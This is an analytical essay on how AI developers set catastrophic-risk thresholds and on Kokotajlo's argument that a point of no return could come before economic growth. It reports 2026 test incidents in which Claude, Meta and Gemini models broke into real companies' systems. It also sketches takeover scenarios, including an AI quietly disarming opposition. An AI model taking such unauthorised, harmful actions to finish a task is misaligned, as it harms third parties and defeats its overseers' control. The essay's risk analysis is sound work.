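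Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined catastrophe as devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in December. Much of it concerns *risk reports*, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models as a whole.

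Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one such assessment. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that its safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm from several other sources. The company still uses capability thresholds and had recently updated two of them, for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

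Governments use similar scales for other emergencies. The UK's National Risk Register rates events such as pandemics and floods on five levels of impact, and its top level starts at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic costs.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Money per death at the lowest values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, "high-impact" power-seeking | None given | More than $1 trillion | – |
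| Shevlane and colleagues, extreme risk | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $10 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $100 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| UK National Risk Register, top level | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds | £10 million |

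OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" is near the bottom of the register's top level, while an incident with 50 deaths falls in the middle level (41 to 200 deaths). But the register covers only the UK. Relative to population, 1,000 deaths there correspond to about 120,000 worldwide, so by that standard OpenAI's threshold is quite low.

The last column compares each definition's threshold for deaths with its threshold for financial damage. OpenAI's older framework is the outlier because its financial threshold is much harder to meet than its threshold for deaths. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that wiped computers at companies around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, so it would take ten such attacks at once to reach $100 billion.

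### OpenAI's five criteria

The size of a possible harm is only one of the things OpenAI considers. It tracks a capability most closely if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
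- *Severe*: the harm could reach the scale described above.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using tools from before frontier AI, such as those available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Three areas currently meet the criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk can count as "net new" even if the type of weapon is old. Chemical weapons have existed for more than a century, but it would be new for a beginner to be able to make one cheaply.

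The "measurable" criterion excludes some very serious risks. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the danger, and nuclear material is also hard to obtain. Google, by contrast, keeps nuclear weapons in the same category as biological ones. OpenAI's tracked categories therefore cover only grave dangers that it believes it can test for, which may not be the gravest ones.

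AI self-improvement differs from the other dangers on the list because it does no direct harm. OpenAI includes it because a sudden acceleration in AI research could create new dangers faster than people could find and control them. One sign of OpenAI's highest level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Google has a similar level for AI that "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. Anthropic's threshold concerned AI that doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April after readers found it unclear.

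These thresholds resemble the economic definitions more than the harm-based ones because they are based on a growth rate, although the growth is in AI capability rather than economic output. Some also require the acceleration to have happened already. A developer that waits for several months of measured acceleration may learn that its oversight is too slow only after AI has progressed too fast for it to keep up. OpenAI partly avoids this problem with an alternative test, which a "superhuman research-scientist agent" would pass before it had accelerated AI progress.

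### From a death toll to a test score

Companies can't test a model for "thousands of deaths", so they have to work back from the harm to something they can measure in a model. Google describes the central step as finding the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for it. For biology, the process goes roughly as follows.

1. Name the outcome. In this case, someone deliberately releases a pathogen and thousands of people die.
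2. Map the path. The developer asks who might attempt this and what stops them today. A state laboratory has trained staff and money. An amateur may have neither the expertise nor anyone to ask when an experiment fails, so expert advice could make a larger difference.
3. Identify the capability that opens the path. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help for someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold requires a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do all the engineering itself when connected to laboratory equipment.
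4. Build a test. OpenAI asks models questions about each stage of an attack, from planning to release, including how to fix problems in laboratory work. It also tests whether they can use relevant tools, such as websites that sell materials. Staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. If the automated scores pass a level set in advance, the company can commission slower studies, including work in real laboratories.
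5. Attach a safeguard. A model at the High threshold needs protection against misuse before outsiders can use it, and strong security to stop anyone stealing it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI began to apply this process to biology before any catastrophe had occurred. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it expanded its tests, brought in outside experts and added security controls.

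Each step depends on a judgement that could be wrong. If amateurs are held back by poor laboratory skills rather than missing knowledge, a model could answer every question perfectly and barely change the danger. A model could also fail every test and still be dangerous if attackers find a path that nobody mapped. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a capability but can't establish that a model has it. The company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't show that the model was below it. That policy makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely, which is the right trade-off for pathogens.

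The capability thresholds also omit the death toll. OpenAI uses the same wording for High biological capability in its 2025 framework, where severe harm means thousands of casualties, and for the second of three tiers in its 2026 framework, where the figure is 50 deaths. That wording refers to a "known biological or chemical threat," which might kill five people or five thousand. The death toll helps developers decide which paths to harm are worth studying, but it doesn't determine how capable a model must be to meet the threshold. Lowering the legal figure from 50 deaths to 20 might not change the tests developers run.

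### The same model in different hands

A capability is only one of the things that determine how much harm follows. A simple calculation separates them. If *N* groups attempt an attack, each succeeds with probability *p₀* without the model and *p₁* with it, and a successful attack kills *D* people, then

extra expected deaths = *N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *D*.

Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack over a decade, the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 20 × 0.009 × 10,000 = 1,800 expected deaths. If better vaccines halve the death toll of an attack, the figure falls to 900, although the model hasn't changed. If instead the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and 200 groups use it, the figure rises to 18,000.

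Developers accept that a model's danger depends partly on the protections against its misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers use and how they test them. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if it plans to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards. Google also considers outside defences. For models that are good at cyberattacks, it recommends less costly security than it otherwise might, partly because defenders can use AI too.

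OpenAI and Google define the threshold by capability because a developer can test a model before release but can't know who will want to misuse it, how quickly hospitals will respond or whether a thief will steal the weights. They first assess what a model could do without safeguards, then decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so a model can be dangerous by the first assessment and still be acceptable by the second.

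OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its safeguards and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

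One of those safeguards is refusal. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate alone can't establish that a model is safe, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. This is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, since real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors for misuse and can stop suspicious activity.

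Safeguards applied at release also do not prevent harm during training. After its agents compromised another company's systems, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which called for a broader approach than the 2025 framework. The company promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to classify Astra.

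### New compared with what?

The calculation above also needs a *baseline*, *p₀*, which is the chance of success without the model. Changing the baseline can make the same model look dangerous or harmless. In biology, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Google's is a world without generative AI.

A fixed baseline prevents danger from building up unnoticed. Suppose that five successive models each raise an amateur's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 0.1% to 1.1%. Each model adds little to the one before, but the fifth makes success eleven times as likely as it was in 2021. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a reason to act.

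A 2021 baseline gets harder to use every year. To measure a model's effect, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI, but search engines now show AI-written answers, and the volunteers may have learned their biology from a chatbot. Researchers can block websites during an experiment, but they can't undo AI's effect on what the volunteers have already learned.

A company also can't use a fixed baseline to work out how much good it would do by withholding a model. In the earlier example, suppose a free model from another developer already lets each group succeed 0.8% of the time. A new model that raises this to 1% adds 20 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths instead of 1,800, so withholding it would save fewer people even though it is just as capable.

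Both companies therefore take other developers' models into account when they choose safeguards. Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

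Using one baseline to classify models and another to choose safeguards is reasonable for a single company but works less well when every company does it. If ten developers release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make almost no difference, though together they cause the entire increase in risk. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than its rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This helps, but developers who follow such a rule still only have to be more careful than the least careful one.

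### Harm that builds up slowly

OpenAI's requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" covers sudden harms that society can recover from and slow harms that nobody can correct. It excludes gradual harms that someone could in principle correct.

Persuasion is the clearest example. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, when the company decided it didn't fit the criteria. OpenAI argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It continued to prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. According to Fortune (2025), specialists were divided over the changes as a whole. Some praised the clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

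Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and version 3.1 retains it as an "exploratory" category. The category covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google agrees that such harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. It sees these as reasons to avoid very costly security measures, but not to leave manipulation out of the framework.

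OpenAI now covers manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to meet European as well as Californian rules. The company has no detailed capability tiers for manipulation, though it has them for biology and cyberattack. It thinks monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, because an influence operation consists of many messages that each look ordinary, so a test of a single conversation may reveal very little.

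Other slow harms could be large enough to count as severe. Suppose a chatbot's poor medical advice causes one extra death a year for every 100,000 users. With 300 million users, that would be 3,000 deaths a year, enough to meet OpenAI's "thousands". But the deaths would not come from a single incident, and the company could correct the advice, so the problem would probably fail the last of the five criteria.

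Developers have a good reason to put such cases elsewhere. Tests before release are most valuable when nobody can repair the damage afterwards, whereas a company can fix a product that causes slow harm once someone notices the harm. At a typical death rate, more than two million of those 300 million users would die each year even without the chatbot. The chatbot would raise that total by only slightly more than 0.1 percent, and the company would need health records and a comparable group of non-users to find the extra deaths.

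## Could AI be dangerous before, or without, changing the economy?

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that AI would probably do something irreversible before it caused economic output to surge. Many people expect the reverse, with the economy giving early warning of dangerous AI, because a system able to overpower humanity could presumably also run a great many businesses.

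The date Kokotajlo wants to predict is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, gives three examples:

- A developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it locked up. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will release their own before anyone can persuade them not to.
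- Weaker AI has spread through the economy and makes so much money that politicians won't slow it down, although its abilities are improving much faster than the methods for controlling it.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but its use has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risks seriously.

Nobody has died in any of these examples, and no AI governs anything. The point of no return therefore differs from the severe harms in company safety policies. It can pass without an incident, and an attack that kills thousands doesn't have to be a point of no return if people can still prevent the next attack. Kokotajlo chose this date because someone who spends ten years training for a career in AI safety needs to know whether the work will still make a difference when the training ends.

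A single date is a simplification, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, because people might lose influence gradually and might already be losing it. If their influence fell by a tenth every year, it would drop below half in the seventh year, but nothing special would happen in that year. The date would depend on how much loss counts as "most".

### Different abilities, different delays

Kokotajlo's main argument is that faster growth and the point of no return are both delayed effects of what AI can do. Other technologies, such as fusion power or space mining, could in principle speed up world growth, but Kokotajlo thinks this unlikely within 20 years. AI will probably need different abilities to raise growth than to cause a point of no return, and the delays may also differ. Anyone who expects the two events to happen together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.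 Kokotajlo compares using growth to predict AI with using temperature records to predict how much coal and oil people will burn.

Kokotajlo defines faster growth as world growth of about 9% a year or more. The criticism applies most strongly to definitions that require growth to have already happened. Cotra's tenfold test avoids most of the delay because it concerns potential growth, and Kokotajlo considers it much better than waiting for world output to double in a year. But the test is still based on the abilities that would raise growth, which may not be the dangerous ones.

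Kokotajlo concludes that growth is a poor measure whether AI's important abilities arrive together or separately. If they arrive almost together, AI would go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply, and growth would rise shortly after the point of no return, too late to be a warning. If they arrive separately, the dangerous abilities could come before or after the profitable ones. The argument is weaker in this second case, because abilities can arrive separately and still in a predictable order.

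### How the danger could come first

One reason to expect AI to become dangerous before it changes the economy is that new abilities usually appear in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. Suppose the first AI with outstanding political judgement costs $1 million a day to run. A political faction might need only one. But at $365 million a year, it would have to replace more than 7,300 people on $50,000 salaries to save an employer money.

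Raising world growth also takes time, because companies have to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors. A war or a coup can be over sooner; Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo later added AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could keep AI out of much of the economy until it was powerful enough to get around the rules.

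An AI with dangerous goals might not need to conquer anything if it could stop people from opposing it until it became stronger, perhaps by supporting respected experts who already believed that its safety training had worked. In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. That description is now out of date, because governments and large companies test for these dangers. A company that dismissed the risks could also use an AI with no goals of its own to win the argument about them.

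In one of Kokotajlo's other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI for themselves, so it never reaches the companies that could use it to raise output. In another, AI speeds up research so much that developers build a dangerous successor before anyone has finished installing the system that would have raised growth. It may also be easier to destroy civilisation than to enrich it. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth. "Dozens" seems high to me, but his comparison would hold even if only one actor could cause such a catastrophe.

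Kokotajlo says that with several scenarios, it is more likely that at least one will happen. This is true, but several of them depend on the same assumption, that a small advantage in AI could bring lasting power. It would also be easy to list ways growth could come first, and Kokotajlo agrees that such scenarios are plausible.

### Conquest before growth

European colonialism is a possible precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and coerced many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia that they did not rule. Yet Kokotajlo finds that growth in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, based on a chart of world output from a model by the economist David Roodman. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth did not rise sharply until about 1850. Kokotajlo argues that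 the point of no return for people outside Europe had passed long before then.

Population estimates from the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic statistics, make this less clear. Output per person changed slowly before industrialization, so population growth is a rough guide to output growth. In the UK, population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Rougher figures for the whole world also show growth doubling, from 0.09% to 0.18%. Someone watching the leading economies might therefore have noticed a change during the conquests. Kokotajlo accepted that the most advanced countries' output was a better measure than world output, and that the history supported the argument less than the essay had suggested.

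The analogy is also limited because European empires had no equivalent of a developer trying to control its own invention, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily. It still shows that a lasting shift in power can happen before economic growth reaches an industrial rate.

### Two uncertain dates

The argument is easier to examine as a pair of sums:

harm date = date of the dangerous ability + delay before the harm

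growth date = date of the profitable ability + delay before growth rises

Harm, which here means a point of no return, could come before faster economic growth even if the profitable ability arrives before the dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that the profitable ability arrives in 2030 and takes six years to raise growth, while the dangerous ability arrives in 2031 and takes one year to cause harm. The harm would then come in 2032 and the faster growth in 2036.

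Now suppose that these dates are averages, and that each actual date is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 4 years for harm and 5 years for growth. If the dates are independent, the gap between them averages 4 years and has a standard deviation of √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 years. The probability that harm comes first is therefore Φ(4 ÷ 6.4) = 0.73, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

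The dates probably aren't independent, since a general slowdown in AI research would delay both. With a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the gap becomes

√(4² + 5² − 2 × ρ × 4 × 5).

With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 3 years and the probability that harm comes first rises to 0.91. The two dates tend to move together, so their order is less likely to reverse.

The claim that growth is a poor guide needs qualifying, because a useful warning sign has to be both early and closely related to the danger. If the two dates were independent, knowing the growth date would not help predict the harm date, but growth would still come first about a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, knowing the growth date would reduce the standard deviation of the harm date from 4 years to 2.4, but growth would usually come too late to help.

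The result depends heavily on the delays. If growth followed the profitable ability by two years instead of six, both dates would average 2032 and either event would be equally likely to come first, whatever the correlation. The calculation also assumes that both events happen. In the independent case, if there is only a 40% chance of a point of no return, the probability of reaching one before growth increases is 0.29 instead of 0.73.

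### Why growth might come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the economy to change visibly first. Much of the debate concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to vastly superhuman ones. In a 2018 post that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Growth would average 19% a year over those four years, before the first year of 100% growth. He still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

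Christiano argues that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might raise growth to 50% a year, and he expects the gap between the two to last years. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed greatly, where people were paying close attention.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a problem with measuring this by GDP. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, total output barely changes until AI's share is large. AI could improve gradually for years and the growth figures would show little. One reply to that essay takes a case in which AI can do any work that people do and AI output triples every year. The following table adds 3% growth in human output:

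| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | – |
| 1 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53.4% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 101.5% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so Christiano's prediction comes true. But growth passes Kokotajlo's 9% only three years before the first one-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would rise by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the prediction would fail.

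The table also assumes that AI can replace people in everything. Suppose instead that people always want two kinds of goods in equal amounts, and AI makes only one kind cheaper to produce. If that kind becomes 10 times cheaper, the economy can produce about 1.8 times as much of both. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 times as much. AI could therefore improve greatly between those two points with little effect on output.

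Christiano has also argued that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could use a new system to speed up the economy before a substantially better one replaced it. In the two-date example, this would shorten the delay before growth. If the delay were one year, the average growth date would be 2031, and the chance of harm coming first would fall to 0.44 if the dates were independent, or 0.37 if their correlation were 0.8. Kokotajlo found the point helpful but did not change position.

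In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett gave a reason to expect longer delays. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who note that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly restructuring. Output may even fall at first while companies pay for it. If AI follows this pattern, growth could slow just as AI becomes more dangerous. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point, but Christiano's argument about development cycles is a reason to think AI will be different.

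A more direct objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so useful AI should come first. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a version of the essay with objections and replies, Kokotajlo answers that one useful system isn't enough to speed up world growth. To do that, AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. Kokotajlo thinks that by then it might well be able to do enough of the dangerous tasks to cause a catastrophe.

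The strength of this objection depends on how many abilities a catastrophe requires. Suppose there are 50 separate routes to a point of no return, and AI has automated a random 30% of tasks. If each route needs three particular tasks, any one route is open with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that at least one is open is about 75%. If each route needs five tasks, the chance that at least one is open falls to about 11%. Real abilities don't arrive at random, and nobody knows the number of routes, but the objection is much stronger if taking power requires AI to have many skills at once.

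Kokotajlo also considers the objection that growth, unlike the point of no return, is easy to measure, and replies that defining the right thing matters more than defining it precisely. Kokotajlo agrees that the stock-market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better guide than world output, since investors can react before the output appears.

### What makes a takeoff slow?

Kokotajlo also suggests defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return instead of by growth. Under this definition, takeoff is slow to the extent that smaller failures give people a chance to learn, the important AI systems differ from each other, many people are worried, several groups are making progress, and the world is already changing in strange ways.

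The same takeoff can be slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's. This would happen if profitable AI existed for years and everyone was alarmed, but companies took so long to install it that the point of no return came before growth rose. The reverse could happen if a government secretly built a human-level system that cost $10,000 per hour of thought. The system might quickly neutralise its opponents, yet remain too expensive for years to transform the economy.

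The definitions also affect what people infer from ordinary economic growth. Someone confident that growth will accelerate before extremely powerful AI arrives will conclude that such AI must still be some way off. Kokotajlo expected it fairly soon, so he concluded that the acceleration would probably not come first. Growth figures alone can't show which of them is right.

### The evidence from 2026

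In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). The company found that one Claude model had got into a production database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

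Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models also lacked the safeguards that released models have. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

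The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN, 2026; *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, 2026).

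People also used AI for deliberate attacks. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* by CyberScoop (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* by Nippon.com (2026). The October rate was about eight times the spring rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the figures don't show how many.

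Economic growth stayed ordinary throughout, and the economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. An observer using a harm-based definition would therefore have recorded much in 2026 that a test of 9% world growth would have missed. The attacks also show how quickly harm can follow. An attacker can start using an AI agent within hours, while a company may first have to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

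These events are still far short of a point of no return, because people have kept their ability to respond. The companies found the intrusions, disclosed them and changed their practices. The National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. However, a lack of worse incidents would not be very reassuring, since all three of Kokotajlo's examples could happen without such an incident.

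The events of 2026 are only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's prediction, because people who expect growth to come before a point of no return, as Christiano does, could also have expected some break-ins. Suppose someone thought the two views equally likely, and gave events like these a 90% chance under Kokotajlo's view and a 60% chance under Christiano's. Seeing the events would raise that person's confidence in Kokotajlo's view from 50% to 60%.

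The year looks more like the world Christiano described in one respect. There have been small failures to learn from, several companies have powerful models, and governments are paying attention. By Kokotajlo's own definition, these are signs of a slow takeoff, even though the growth Christiano expected with them has not appeared.

### Economic change without a disaster

AI could also change the economy a great deal without a severe incident. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important.

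Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades because there are limits to how fast researchers can invent methods, companies can turn them into products, and people and organisations can adopt those products. Even with much more advanced AI, they expect people and organisations to remain mainly in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

AI could make the world much richer without meeting the stricter growth tests. If it raised world growth from 3% to 4% for 30 years, output at the end would be about a third higher than without the increase. Historians might well compare that with the effect of electricity, but growth would stay far below Cotra's 20% to 30%.

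Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents.

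The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too easily from AI's gradual effects that it is like earlier technologies. Effects may be gradual only at first. In the table above, for example, AI adds only a few percentage points to growth in its first year, but four years later output doubles.

Slow adoption is also only partly reassuring. If hospitals, banks and factories take decades to adopt AI, growth will be delayed, but criminals and armies may adopt it sooner. The bottlenecks that make a sudden economic transformation less likely could therefore make Kokotajlo's order of events more likely. Kapoor and colleagues take severe risks seriously and want society to become more resilient, so that it can withstand misuse of AI as well as prevent it. They call resilience the most neglected defence. In the two-date model, resilience could delay the harm date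 or prevent the harm altogether. A long period without disaster would not prove that AI was harmless, because safeguards might be all that stopped a dangerous model such as GPT-6 Astra from causing one.

### Losing influence as the economy grows

Economic change could itself cause a point of no return. In Kokotajlo's second example, AI's profits create too much political opposition to slowing it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops a broader version of this idea, in which people lose influence through many small, individually reasonable decisions to rely on AI, even if no system rebels or kills anyone.

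Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and sellers need customers. As AI takes over more of the work, those in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants. If workers who produce 60% of a country's output go on strike, the government has to negotiate, but if they produce only 5%, it may be able to wait. The owners of the AI could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, making it harder to pass laws that would restore the balance.

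The two dates are closely related in this scenario, but growth comes first because it helps cause the loss of control. A rise in growth could then be a useful warning, if people were willing to act on it while getting richer.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI would leave people powerless by default. Citizens could still vote, tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds. Earlier machines also replaced much human labour without leaving people powerless, but they created new work that only people could do, and AI might not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI, so the disagreement is partly about whether companies and governments will still need human supervisors once those supervisors cost more than they add.

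Economic growth alone would be a crude measure of this danger. A country growing by 30% a year could face little of it if citizens owned the machines and could still vote out the government. The danger could be greater in a country growing by 4% a year if its army, tax office and newspapers gradually stopped needing people, even if no incident killed anyone.

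## Does it count if the disruption is temporary?

People can lose influence to AI gradually and permanently, or suffer a sudden shock and recover. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to shut down a country's banks for a month, and five years later the economy is where it would have been without the attack. Under a harm-based definition, the attack counts if it did enough damage, even though the economy recovered. Philosophers would not call it an existential catastrophe, because they reserve that term for permanent losses. Most economic definitions of transformative AI don't specify how long faster growth has to last, so they don't settle whether a temporary disruption counts.

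### Change that nobody can undo

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone make permanence the test of whether AI is transformative. They asked what technologies as different as electricity and nuclear weapons had in common, and concluded that both had changed human life irreversibly. They call a change irreversible if its effects last a long time, undoing it would be impossible or extremely costly, and it creates or destroys something that has no substitute. Because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory, they use the term *practically irreversible* for a change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has happened.

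Electricity meets this test because people depend on it. A government that tried to get rid of it would close hospitals and stop trade, and a great many people would die. Nuclear weapons meet the test because they changed what governments have to fear from each other. Even if a country dismantled its warheads, its rivals would still know how to build them, so the great powers would still have to plan for nuclear war.

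A permanent change can also be trivial. Most English keyboards still have the QWERTY layout, which dates from an 1878 patent, because too many people are used to it to switch to a better one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how many areas of life a change affects and how large it is, which gives them three levels:

| Level | What changes for good | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
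| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Systems that people can direct in ordinary language |
| Radically transformative | The same, but enough to alter basic measures of human progress or reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

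Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs at the top level of this table, so "transformative" now refers to changes of very different sizes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper about a strategy game called Intelligence Rising, suggested that the effects of generative AI were already starting to resemble the middle level. Someone could accept this and still think transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense was decades away.

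Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI surveillance could permanently change policing and the power of the state without any further technical advance, though they expected this to depend more on politics than on technology. They acknowledged that surveillance might belong on a higher level if it made authoritarian rule very hard to overthrow.

A system doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed war but didn't transform everything else, and radically transformative AI could arrive without any smaller transformation as a warning. All three levels are based on potential, so a system can qualify before it has changed anything.

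Requiring permanence excludes some real harms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems because humanity has made much progress against such biases over the past century, which suggests they are reversible. Society may be able to reverse them over a hundred years, but a man who spends six months in jail because a face-recognition program confused him with someone else doesn't get that time back when the developer fixes the program.

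### Disasters that people recover from

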